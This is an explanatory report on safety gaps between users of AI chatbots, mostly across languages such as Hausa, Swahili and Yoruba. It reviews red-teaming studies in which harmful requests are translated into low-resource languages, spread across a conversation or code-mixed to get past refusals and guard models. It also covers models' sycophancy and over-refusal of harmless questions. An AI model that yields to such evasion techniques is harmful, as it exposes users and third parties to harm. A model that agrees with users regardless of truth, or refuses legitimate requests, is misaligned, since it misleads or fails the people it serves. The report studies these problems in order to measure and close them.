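# Who gets the safest AI: fairness in how safeguards are distributed among users

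## What does it mean for one user to get a safer AI system than another?

More than a billion people use AI chatbots, but the chatbots do not protect them all equally well. How much protection someone gets can depend on the language they write in, the plan they pay for, the country they live in and how vulnerable they are.

Suppose two people with tuberculosis have taken pills for two months and now feel well. Each asks ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI, whether they can stop. One lives in London, pays for a subscription and writes in English. The other lives in Kano, in northern Nigeria, uses the free plan and writes in Hausa, a West African language. The correct answer to both is no, because standard treatment runs for six months and stopping early is a major cause of resistance to rifampicin, one of the main drugs. The question comes from *Safety That Does Not Transfer*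 (Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026), which tested other AI models in English and Hausa.

Their apps have the same name but run different models. In late 2026 free users get GPT-5.6 Luna, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*, while paying subscribers are moving to the newer GPT-6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. The Londoner can also set the app to English. The languages listed in OpenAI's *How to change your language setting in ChatGPT* include Swahili, Somali and Amharic but not Hausa, though the model may still reply in Hausa to someone who writes in it.

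The person in Kano may still get an equally good answer, because a cheaper model can be as careful as an expensive one. But a test of what the Londoner gets is weak evidence about what the person in Kano gets. If one answer protects the person asking better than the other, there is a *safety gap*, meaning a difference in protection between two groups of users of the same or comparable AI systems.

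### Where the safeguards sit

A *safeguard* is anything that lowers the chance of a harmful answer or action. Knowing roughly how companies build a chatbot makes it easier to see where safeguards are added.

The core of the system is a language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to produce text of its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of its training. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts its *weights*, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. This gives the model broad knowledge. In post-training, developers refine it with examples of good answers and with rewards for the kinds of answer that people rate highly. They also train it to refuse dangerous requests. Because this training changes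 the weights, its effects carry over to every app that anyone builds on the model.

The company adds instructions and filters around the model. It places the instructions, called the *system prompt*, before the user's message to steer the model. A filter is often a *guard model*, a separate model that checks the user's prompts or the main model's answers and blocks harmful ones.

The product can also include safeguards. ChatGPT estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 and applies extra safeguards if so, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). It also points people in crisis to helplines. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that when automated systems flag a conversation for possible violence, trained staff review it and can ban the user or, if the threat looks imminent and credible, notify the police.

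Companies stack these layers because each one fails sometimes. OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its trained safeguards can weaken over a long conversation. ChatGPT may give a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, then give an answer that breaks its own rules many messages later. OpenAI also admitted that its filters had let some content through because they underestimated its severity.

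The same model can therefore come with very different protection. In an older example, Proof News asked Anthropic's Claude model whether climate change is a hoax. The company's public chatbot firmly rejected the idea, but through the API, the interface that outside developers use to build their own apps, Claude replied that there were reasonable arguments on multiple sides. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) compared app and API access more systematically. ChatGPT's app resisted their attacks better than its API did, but the app was mostly running a smaller model, so they could not tell whether the added safeguards or the different model explained the result. They concluded that a user's protection depends on the whole product, including which model it runs. That seems right, and it means a safety score for "the model" may describe something few members of the public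 ever use.

### Three kinds of safety

People use "safety" for at least three different jobs.

Most safety tests measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests, such as requests for instructions on building a bomb or hurting oneself. Refusal protects the user from self-harm and other people from harm by the user. A model can also mistake a harmless request for a dangerous one and refuse it, which is called *over-refusal*.

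Correct advice protects people who ask in good faith and those who depend on them, such as the feverish child of a parent who asks about malaria. In the tuberculosis case, the patient's question gives the model nothing to refuse, and the harm comes from a fluent, confident wrong answer. Oladimeji and colleagues argue that refusal tests cannot detect this failure, and they propose counting the answers that are wrong, confident and free of any warning. Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026), in *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*, also treat factual reliability as part of safety. They warn that when developers correct a model's facts in English, the correction may never reach users of other languages.

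The remaining job is to protect third parties from misuse, including people who may never have used a chatbot. Refusal is one way to do this, along with monitoring, bans and calls to the police, so this category overlaps somewhat with refusal. It is still a separate category because much of this work happens out of the user's sight and benefits someone else.

A system can be good at refusing harmful requests and bad at helping with harmless ones. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 500 harmful prompts in Hausa. The model refused all of them, but only because it could produce very little in Hausa. An automated judge rated 96% of the refusals as poor Hausa, and the model often had not engaged with the prompt at all. On 200 harmless prompts, it scored 0.26 out of 1 for helpfulness,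 with half credit for partial answers.

A chatbot could also have the opposite problem, giving excellent medical advice in Hausa but having a filter that works properly only in English, so that a Hausa request for weapon instructions gets through. The tuberculosis patient in Kano would still get good medical advice, but the possible victims of the weapon could live anywhere and speak any language. The attacker wouldn't need to speak Hausa either. Translating a harmful request into a language with little training data is a known way to get past safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, although many current models resist it.

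### Four lines along which protection can vary

Of the differences between users, researchers have studied *language* most. The worry is greatest for *low-resource languages*, which have little digital text to train on, however many people speak them. Hausa is one, even though Lemofouet and colleagues put its speakers at over 200 million. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), over half of ChatGPT's active users mainly use a language other than English. The most common of those languages are Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, which have far more text than Hausa, so "non-English" is too broad a category to identify the people most at risk.

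*Payment* matters because companies offer *access tiers*, which are levels of service such as free, low-cost, premium or business, each with its own model, limits and terms. *Place* matters because some safeguards depend on local services. According to OpenAI, in August 2025 ChatGPT referred people in crisis to the 988 hotline in the United States, to the Samaritans in Britain, and nearly everywhere else to an international directory of helplines. A person in crisis in Kano, Nigeria, would have had to take an extra step to reach a helpline. *Vulnerability* covers age, illness and distress. Companies often deliberately give more vulnerable users greater protection, as with the extra safeguards for teenagers.

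These dividing lines tend to overlap. Someone who writes in Hausa probably lives in a poorer country and is probably less likely to pay. If a user in Kano gets a worse answer than a user in London, the cause could be the language, the plan or the place. To isolate language, a tester has to ask the same question in English and Hausa, on the same plan and in the same country. To isolate payment, the tester has to keep the language fixed and switch plans.

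The disadvantages of using a cheaper model and of using a minority language may also compound each other. In the test by Oladimeji and colleagues, where a correct answer scored 2 and an actively harmful one −1, five small models that run on ordinary computers averaged 0.43 points below one leading commercial model in English and 1.78 points below it in Hausa. The study was small (128 answers, scored by two Hausa speakers without clinical training) and did not compare different plans of the same chatbot. Still, if the pattern holds more widely, anyone who tests cheap models only in English, or minority languages only on the best models, will miss the people who face both disadvantages.

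### Parity and a floor

Someone who objects to a safety gap might want *parity*, which is equal protection for all users, or a *safety floor*, which is a minimum level of protection that every user gets, whatever they pay or earn and whatever language they speak.

Suppose a safety floor requires that no group get harmful answers to more than 1% of a set of test prompts. If English speakers get them 0.2% of the time and Hausa speakers 0.8%, the system meets the floor but not parity. The floor would also let a company sell a safer premium plan, as long as the free plan stayed within the limit. Parity is stricter in that it would forbid this, but it doesn't limit how often harmful answers occur. If both groups got them 3% of the time, the system would achieve parity and fail the floor. A company could even reach parity by stripping safeguards from its best-protected customers, a change that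 helps nobody and that philosophers call *levelling down*.

Equal protection can also require different safeguards for different people, because a 14-year-old and a 40-year-old who get the same treatment may run quite different risks. OpenAI, for example, wrote that it originally specified one ideal behaviour for all of its users and later added protections for those it knew to be under 18.

### Measuring a gap

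How large a gap looks depends heavily on the choice of measure. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot answers safely 99.5% of the time for one group and 98.5% of the time for another. The scores differ by one percentage point, and most people would call them about the same. But the *unsafe-answer rate*, the share of test prompts that get a harmful answer, is three times as high for the second group (1.5% compared with 0.5%).

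Both descriptions are correct. The ratio compares the risk to members of each group, and the difference in points gives the number of extra harmful answers, which here is one more per hundred prompts. Ratios can mislead when the rates are tiny, since 0.003% is also three times 0.001%, while differences in points can hide how unequal the risks are, since the gap between 40% and 41% is also one point. It is best to give both, along with the rates themselves.

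Rare failures are hard to compare with small tests. At the rates in the example, testing 200 prompts per group would produce, on average, one harmful answer in one group and three in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By the standard formula, a tester needs roughly 1,550 prompts per group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size at the usual 5% significance level.

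Measured harm rates also depend on how "harmful" is defined. The two scorers in the Hausa study disagreed over whether a garbled reply to a medical emergency counts as harm, since it contains nothing dangerous but leaves a sick person without urgent help. The small models' harm rate in Hausa was 38% or 25%, depending on how Oladimeji and colleagues settled those cases.

A one-point difference in unsafe-answer rates is serious because so many people use these systems. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news brief that cites Bloomberg, reports that ChatGPT has over 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom over 100 million pay. If a billion users each have ten conversations a week, and one conversation in a thousand raises a risky subject, there are 10 million risky conversations a week. Raising the unsafe-answer rate from 0.5% to 1.5% would increase the number of harmful answers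 from 50,000 to 150,000 a week, which adds more than 5 million a year. Many would do no damage, because people ignore advice or check it elsewhere. Real conversations are also usually milder than test prompts, so the true rates could be much lower. But even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, there would still be more than 50,000 extra harmful answers a year.

An overall average can hide nearly all of this gap. If the badly protected group makes up 1% of users and everyone else has the 0.5% rate, the average unsafe-answer rate is 0.51%. The company can then truthfully report that its chatbot answers safely 99.5% of the time, the same figure it would report with no gap.

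## Are AI systems less safe in languages other than English?

Many AI systems are less safe in languages other than English, but the gap is far smaller than it was in 2023, and on standard tests it has almost disappeared for the best commercial models. A few models do worse in English. Smaller models that anyone can download often still have a large gap. But nearly all of this evidence concerns requests that a model should refuse. What matters to the tuberculosis patient in Kano is whether ordinary questions get equally good answers in every language, and researchers know much less about that.

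### The early findings

In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English prompts into other languages and tried them on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Translating them into low-resource languages raised the share that got past the safeguards from under 1% to 79%, while languages with more text had much lower rates, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). The 79% counts a prompt as successful if it worked in any of several languages, so it applies to an attacker who can try them all. The rate was lower for someone who speaks only one of those languages. For Zulu alone it was over 50%, according to *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026).

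Deng and colleagues followed in 2024 with MultiJail, 315 prompts in ten languages that many later researchers have reused. Prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely as those in high-resource ones to draw harmful content, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies. This held even when the testers added no instructions meant to trick the model. Most of the prompts still asked for something harmful, though, so the finding is weak evidence about everyday questions.

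### Repeating the tests on newer models

Translation alone is now much less likely to get a model to answer a harmful prompt. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tried 47 of the MultiJail prompts in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu on seven commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. In Deng's original test, an older OpenAI model gave harmful answers to 83% of the Swahili prompts.

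That is a big change, but it doesn't prove the gap is gone. English had the lowest rate for all seven models, and 47 prompts per language are too few to reliably detect a gap of several points. The models were also fairly old by the time the paper appeared.

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya et al., 2026) repeated the MultiJail test on 13 mostly recent models and collected 81,900 answers. The models gave unsafe answers to 24.5% of prompts in Swahili, Bengali and Javanese, compared with 22.2% in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. The paper describes this difference as statistically insignificant (p = 0.24), which is odd because a simple test on so many answers would normally detect a difference of 2.3 percentage points.

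The average gap is a poor guide because three models account for nearly all of it. Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, was 17.4 points less safe in the low-resource languages, EXAONE 3.5-7.8B was 9.4 points less safe and Mistral Large 3 was 8.8 points less safe. The gaps of the other ten average about zero. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were very slightly safer in the low-resource languages. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was 2.8 points less safe in the results Lee and colleagues list, although they write that every leading model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google was within one point.

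*AIR-BENCH Live* (July 2026) tests newer models and scores their safety from 0 to 1. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 1.00 in English and across all four languages tested. These perfect scores are reassuring, but the test is too easy to reveal any gap these two models may have. Google's older Gemini 2.5 Flash had the biggest drop, from 0.65 in English to 0.53 overall. The overall score includes English, so the model must have averaged about 0.49 in the other three languages.

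### Models that do worse in English

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found many exceptions to the usual view that safeguards weaken as a language gets rarer. They gave the MultiJail prompts to 16 models from five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok), varying settings such as the randomness of the answers to produce 61 configurations. They sent every prompt ten times, because a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time, and collected 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 judged the answers. On a sample of 300, it agreed with human raters about whether an answer was safe at least 93% of the time.

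A raw failure rate mixes several things together. If a model gives harmful answers to 10% of Swahili prompts, the model may be weak in every language, Swahili may be hard for it, or a few odd prompts may be to blame. Zhang and colleagues separated these with *item response theory*, which exam designers use to tell good students from easy exams. A student's chance of getting a question right depends on the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. Here the model is the student, and a safe answer counts as a right one:

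P(safe) = σ( α × [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

The first bracket is ability, where θ is the model's general robustness and δ adjusts it for the language. The second bracket is difficulty, where β is how hard the prompt is in English, γ is how much harder the language makes every prompt, and τ is any extra difficulty this prompt has in this language. α measures how sharply the prompt separates robust models from weak ones, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition.

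Suppose a model has a robustness of 2, a prompt has a difficulty of 0 in English, and α is 1. The model then answers safely 88% of the time. If another language adds 1 to the difficulty, the rate falls to 73%.

The formula needs some fixed points to distinguish a hard language from a set of hard prompts. The researchers picked the 40 prompts on which the models behaved most alike across languages and held τ close to zero for those. Examiners similarly put the same few questions into two versions of an exam so that they can compare the marks.

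Of the 61 configurations tested, 22 were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. The count makes this result look more common than it is, because it mostly reflects a few models counted at several settings. Grok gave harmful answers to 22.0% of the prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. OpenAI's models often followed the usual pattern of being more vulnerable in low-resource languages, with their highest rates of harmful answers in Swahili or Javanese.

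Misunderstanding the question probably doesn't explain why Grok looked safe in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues found that only about 2% of Grok's answers showed incomprehension, and correcting for this changed the failure rates by less than a percentage point. The reversal also appeared in 22 of 53 configurations on a second set of prompts.

Even so, particular prompts caused more trouble in rarer languages. After adjusting for each language's overall difficulty, 44% of prompts were harder in Javanese than in English and 34% were harder in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. This happened more often with prompts about physical harms, such as theft and weapons, than with prompts about abstract harms, such as discrimination. Answers in low-resource languages also varied more between attempts, so a tester who asks each question only once can easily miss failures.

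The study also found flaws in MultiJail, on which many results in this field depend. One translation had changed "hot-wire a car" to "warm a car", so a helpful answer to the translated question can be mistaken for a failure to refuse the original. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 prompts as benign or mostly harmless.

Differences between languages may also depend on where the test prompts came from. In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues tested 14 models in English and Korean on 1,235 tasks about weapons, terrorism, crime and leaked secrets. Scores for harmful content, on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged about 10 points lower in Korean. But people had refined these prompts against models from American companies, and translation may have made them less effective. When the researchers switched to plain requests of a sentence or two, the average difference shrank to 0.9 points. The five closed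 models, whose companies keep the weights private, complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 points on average, while five open models from outside Korea, whose weights anyone can download, complied more often, by 6.0 points.

Some results in which English looks weaker probably reflect the prompts more than the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues doubt that this explains Grok's results, because Grok looked weaker in English on two sets of prompts that different teams had built in different ways. But both sets were translated into the other languages, so the question seems open.

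### Open models

The Korean result fits a wider pattern in which open models have the larger safety gaps between languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a small test in which Llama-3.1-8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful prompts in English, but 35 unsafe answers in 375 attempts (9.3%) when the same prompts were in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. If the true rate in English were also 9.3%, the chance of seeing no unsafe answers in 75 attempts would be less than one in a thousand. However, software did both the translating and the judging, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba results.

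*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) covers up to 59 languages. Translating a common set of harmful requests raised the rate of unsafe answers by Olmo, an open model, from 0% to 13.7%. A Llama model in the same tests failed most often in English, while the other two studies found the opposite for Llama 3.1-8B. The studies used different translations and may have used different versions of Llama. *Lumen-bench* (2026) also reports a gap that varies by language and prompt.

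Welo Data, a company that sells multilingual evaluation, ran the test with the most languages. Its report, *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), compares English with 78 low-resource languages, using ten models and more than 210,000 answers. The rate of unsafe answers was 20 to 25 percentage points higher in the low-resource languages than in English for the worst-affected models, about 15 points higher for a middle group and 6 to 9 points higher for a third group. The remaining models had high rates in all languages, including English, so their gap was small. The odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in the Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan families, which include many African languages, than in low-resource languages related to English and Hindi.

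These numbers warrant caution. Welo Data has a commercial interest in finding a gap, and it doesn't name the models, so readers can't tell whether they are current. It translated the prompts by machine and had people check only some of them. A mistranslated prompt may produce a garbled answer, which an automatic grader could score as safe or unsafe.

Welo Data also emphasises how often a prompt that a model refused in English got an unsafe answer after translation. This comparison overstates the effect of language. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so some of the refused prompts would have got an unsafe answer on a second attempt in English too. A fairer test compares the rate of unsafe answers across all prompts in each language.

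### West African languages

The largest gap in refusal rates reported for a fairly recent commercial model is between English and Nigerian languages. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with harmful requests in January 2026. The model refused about 90% of them in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a language with roughly 2 million speakers.

Taken at face value, these figures would mean that the model's safeguards mostly fail in Hausa. But there were only 14 prompts per language, so the fall from 90% to 35% is a fall from about 13 refusals to 5. The English prompts were blunt, while those in the other languages placed the request in a cultural or historical setting, so the comparison changes two things at once. Faruna's software also looked for English phrases such as "I can't", so it could count a polite refusal in Yoruba as compliance. (It treated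 very short answers as refusals, which may have offset this a little.)

Other tests suggest that the gap is real but smaller. Gemini 2.5 Flash also had the biggest drop in *AIR-BENCH Live*, though with different languages. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested six models and found almost no gap in Yoruba or Nigerian Pidgin for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the previous version. In the same tests, GPT-4o mini, a cheap OpenAI model, complied with harmful requests 18% of the time in English and 41% of the time in Yoruba. Llama 3.3 70B was 15 points worse in Pidgin than in English.

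A low rate of harmful answers in these languages can reflect a model's poor grasp of the language rather than its safety. One older model, Aya 101, complied with harmful requests far less often in Yoruba than in English, but that counts as safety only if it understood them. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes models that repeated themselves, copied the prompt or made things up, above all in Twi, a language of Ghana. One of them, AfriqueQwen, often followed harmful instructions in English. A model that produces nonsense in Twi will look safer than one that writes Twi well. Similarly, the small model in the previous section's Hausa test refused every harmful request because it could hardly write Hausa.

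Automatic judges can instead make answers in other languages look safer than they are. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) used a judge to score 163 answers to requests in Igbo, first as written and then in translation. The judge labelled 46.6% of the originals harmful and 57.1% of the translations. It changed its verdict from safe to harmful on 31 answers and from harmful to safe on 14. Translation can distort an answer, so the higher figure is not necessarily the right one. But the two scorings of the same answers differ by about ten points, which is larger than many reported safety gaps between languages.

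### Agreeing with the user

A model can also fail people through *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user whether or not the user is right. This is probably more common than helping someone build a bomb, since plenty of people ask chatbots to confirm mistaken beliefs.

In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in six small to medium-sized open models, using 1.1 million test items in 38 languages. For each prompt, they prepared one reply that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused. They then calculated which reply the model was more likely to produce, averaging over each reply's length so that longer replies were not at a disadvantage. The models did not write any answers.

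All six models favoured agreement more in five languages that barely feature in their later training, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in languages with plenty of text. The increase ranged from 11 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 36 points for Sarvam-M. In the study's low-resource group, which includes Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, Sarvam-M, whose developers had focused on Indian languages, showed no such increase, and Google's Gemma 3 showed almost none. This suggests that developers can avoid a gap in the languages they work on.

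Dangerous topics got no extra protection. For Qwen 2.5 7B, agreement rose by 18 points on neutral subjects and by 20 points on subjects such as illegal activities and drug use. Guessing by models that couldn't read Khmer would not explain the results, because it would lead to agreement about half the time, and several models passed 70% on dangerous topics in the five least-covered languages. Some other feature of the prepared replies, such as simpler wording, could still have influenced the models' choices, and a model's preference between two fixed texts is only a rough guide to what it would write itself. The result is a good reason to test real conversations, which Shah and colleagues did not do.

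### The dual curse

Speakers of low-resource languages may get both more harmful answers and less help with harmless requests. Lucas and colleagues call this the *dual curse*. The idea goes back to *The Language Barrier* (2024), in which Shen and colleagues gave GPT-4 malicious prompts in 19 languages. The share of harmful answers was about 1% in English and 35% in low-resource languages, including 32% in Hausa and 38% in Igbo. GPT-4 interpreted the instruction correctly and gave a relevant reply about 80% of the time in low-resource languages and almost 100% of the time in high-resource ones.

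Lucas and colleagues describe the second half of the curse partly as over-refusal, where models refuse legitimate questions about local history or religion. Shen and colleagues instead measured the relevance of replies to malicious prompts, so an irrelevant reply was a failure to follow the instruction, not a refusal to help with something harmless. Lucas and colleagues also open with an example about GPT-5 in Javanese and cite Shen's paper for it, but that paper appeared before GPT-5 existed.

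Harmless prompts give better evidence of over-refusal. Lee and colleagues paired each hostile prompt with a harmless one on a similar subject, and found that some models refused up to about twice as many of the harmless prompts in Korean as in English.

It is harder to show that the same model both refuses more harmless requests and gives more harmful answers in a given language. A model that becomes more cautious should refuse more harmless requests but give fewer harmful answers. That is roughly what happened with the closed models in Korean, where users got more protection but less help. For both rates to get worse together, the model has to become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. GPT-4 had a version of this problem in Shen's test. There is little evidence for current models, because few researchers report both rates for the same model in the same low-resource language.

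### Ordinary questions

Hostile prompts are a poor measure of how safe a chatbot is for ordinary users, for whom the main danger is bad advice. The few existing tests of advice in different languages, including the Hausa medical study from the previous section, use small samples or little-used models.

*HerHealthEval* (2026) contains 540 matched messages about women's health in each of English, French and Arabic. In 174 of them, the right response was to tell the woman to see a doctor. The unmodified model wrongly treated these cases as routine most often in English, at 72%, compared with 63% in French and 64% in Arabic.

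The researchers then trained the model further on examples in all three languages. The English figure hardly changed, but in French and Arabic the model missed about 173 of the 174 cases. Anyone who had checked only the English results would have thought the update harmless. A corrected version lowered the error rate to 56–59% in all three languages. That is close to parity, but it still leaves more than half of the women who need a doctor without the right advice, which no sensible safety floor would allow.

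### How far the evidence reaches

Literature reviews agree that safeguards tend to be weaker outside English, but their evidence is dated. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviews 43 papers, the latest from June 2025. Lucas and colleagues reviewed 207 studies, only 18 of which seriously tested low-resource languages, and the review's main figures come from GPT-4. The 79% failure rate reported in a 2026 review was measured on a model that OpenAI has since replaced many times.

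Comparing results between studies is risky too. Zhang and colleagues found failure rates between 2% and 28% on the MultiJail prompts, depending on the configuration, while Lee and colleagues found an average above 20% on the same prompts. The models differed, and the two teams probably also used different standards for an unsafe answer. The difference between languages within one study is more informative than the level of harm in any single language.

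There is fairly strong evidence that the safety gap between English and other languages has narrowed for leading closed models. Separate teams reached similar results with different judges, and the remaining gaps for OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models are too small to matter much on these tests. For open models, the gap is often ten points or more, and it varies so much between models that only a direct test can show whether a given model is safe in a given language.

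The newest models in any of these comparisons are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but ChatGPT's free users and subscribers now get newer ones. Simply translating a harmful request probably doesn't get past the newer models much more often than it got past earlier ones. This is a guess about refusals, and it doesn't extend to medical advice or sycophancy, where nobody has shown that the older models had closed the gap between English and other languages. It also may not hold for every language, because MultiJail, which supplies much of the reassuring evidence, includes Swahili, Bengali and Javanese but not Hausa.

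## Why does protection weaken in some languages, and can it be repaired?

A company deserves some blame for a safety gap that it could close cheaply but doesn't, though not for one that nobody can close. Much of the gap in refusals looks closable. In one 2026 experiment, 64 example prompts in each language helped raise refusals of harmful requests by about half. Wrong advice in a language the model handles poorly is harder to fix, and far fewer researchers have tried.

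### Too little text

A model learns a language during pre-training from whatever text its developers can collect. Researchers often estimate how much text is available in a language from its share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) classify a language as high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of the archive and low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1%. Swahili, Yoruba and Amharic all fall below 0.1%, though each has tens of millions of speakers.

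A model trained on little text in a language misreads questions and writes poor answers, which directly harms someone asking about tuberculosis pills. Refusals should be less affected, because a model needs only a rough understanding of a request for a bomb recipe to refuse it. A company can pay people to write or translate more text, but it can't collect Hausa web pages that nobody has written, so the shortage of text is probably the hardest cause to remove.

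### Safety examples mostly in English

Models learn to refuse in post-training, mostly from English examples. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) examined 24 top-ranked models whose developers had published a system report. Twenty supported many languages, but only five of the reports described safety training and testing in several languages. Some developers may have done this work without reporting it. Published research also favors English. At the main language-technology conferences, English-only safety papers outnumbered other safety papers by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. About half of the English-only papers did not name the language studied.

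Safety training carries over only partly to low-resource languages. Faruna cites an earlier study in which training on human feedback cut harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages but by only 20% in low-resource ones.

The safety data that does exist in other languages is often worse than its labels suggest. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) audited 20 datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French, and traced some supposedly native-written material back to machine-translated English. It found no native-language examples about self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili.

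One of the audited projects put Hausa and Swahili through the same translation and checking process. Only the Swahili text passed the project's quality threshold. Onuoha and colleagues take this as evidence that the gaps are "measurable and addressable, not inherent". It does show that the gaps are measurable, but Hausa probably needs more effort than Swahili to reach the same quality, since the same process gave worse results in Hausa.

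The audit also links scarce data to a weakness that simple tests miss. Marx and Dunaiski rarely got harmful answers from a single translated request, but Onuoha and colleagues note that the same researchers succeeded 42% to 71% of the time when they spread the request over a conversation in a low-resource language. Companies may have fixed the failure that was easiest to test. Those rates show a language gap only if the same attack works less often in English.

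### Guard models that cover few languages

Llama Guard, a widely used guard model from Meta, supports eight languages, none of them native to Africa. *PL-Guard* (2025) lists them as English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai.

Guard models can fail badly in languages they weren't trained on. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen, 2025), from the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba, compares several guard models using F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a model misses harmful content or flags harmless content. WildGuard, whose training data is in English, scored 93.9 on English prompts but averaged 37.5 across 30 less common languages.

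### Harms that translated tests miss

A translated test covers only the dangers that its English-speaking writers thought of. Yong and colleagues give the example of "banana", which in South-East Asia can be an insult for people of Asian descent who have adopted Western values. A filter trained on translated English examples is unlikely to flag it. Banerjee and colleagues describe a study of 11 cultures in which small and medium-sized models passed standard toxicity tests but gave answers that local reviewers judged harmful or insensitive. Training the models on those reviewers' preferences reduced the problem substantially.

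Translated tests also rarely include the mixed-language writing that many people use. Banerjee and colleagues report that harmful requests succeeded about 9% of the time in plain English and about 69% when attackers rephrased them in a mixture of languages.

For refusals, though, local detail seems to matter less than people often suggest. *How I Aligned Your Model* compares plain translations of harmful requests with versions that name local groups, events or institutions. On its main test, seven of the eight open models gave harmful answers less often to the localised versions, although some requests got a harmful answer only after localisation. But nearly all of these requests began as English test prompts, so the comparison provides little evidence about harms that have no English counterpart.

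### What happens inside the model

A model that answers a harmful request in Swahili may have failed to detect the harm, or may have detected it and answered anyway. Researchers can't tell which from its answers alone, so they study its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt.

Aziz and colleagues gave three small open models harmful and harmless prompts in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of the harmful prompts in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. They refused only about 10% of the harmless prompts in the low-resource languages.

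The team then averaged the activations for harmful prompts and for harmless ones across ten high-resource languages. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, v, that points from harmless to harmful. Every new prompt x gets a harmfulness score:

s(x) = h(x) · v

Here h(x) stands for the prompt's activations, and the score measures how far they lie along v. This direction also affects behaviour. When the researchers removed it, refusals of harmful prompts in high-resource languages fell almost to zero in Qwen2.5 and below 15% in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1.

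The same scores also distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones in low-resource languages. In most of the 23 languages, a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one more than 85% of the time, and even the worst low-resource results were far above the 50% expected by chance. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower overall, often too low to trigger a refusal.

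*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* paints a bleaker picture of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. It starts from the same kind of difference between harmful and harmless prompts, calculated once in English (r_en) and once in another language (r_lang), and measures how much of the English signal survives:

retained signal = (r_lang · r_en) / (r_en · r_en)

A retained signal of 100% would mean that harmful prompts in another language stand out from harmless ones along the English direction as strongly as they do in English. Across three models and four languages, the retained signal was under 10% in every case except Swahili in Llama, where it was 27%. In six of the 12 cases it was slightly negative, meaning that harmful prompts scored slightly lower than harmless ones.

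Both studies conclude that models can understand a harmful request without refusing it. In one example from the second study, the model Mistral wrote a fluent, grammatical Swahili answer that fulfilled a harmful request.

A weak signal can also still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Suppose harmful prompts score 10 points above harmless ones in English but only 1 point above them in Swahili, so that Swahili retains 10% of the signal. If Swahili scores otherwise vary by only a fraction of a point, the two kinds of prompt are still easy to tell apart, even though none scores high enough to trigger a refusal.

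The negative results are harder to reconcile. In Qwen2.5, the retained signal for Swahili was about −1%, yet Aziz and colleagues found that harmful prompts scored reliably higher in the same language and model family. The teams used different prompts and measured different layers, and one used English alone while the other pooled ten languages. Any of these differences could explain the conflict.

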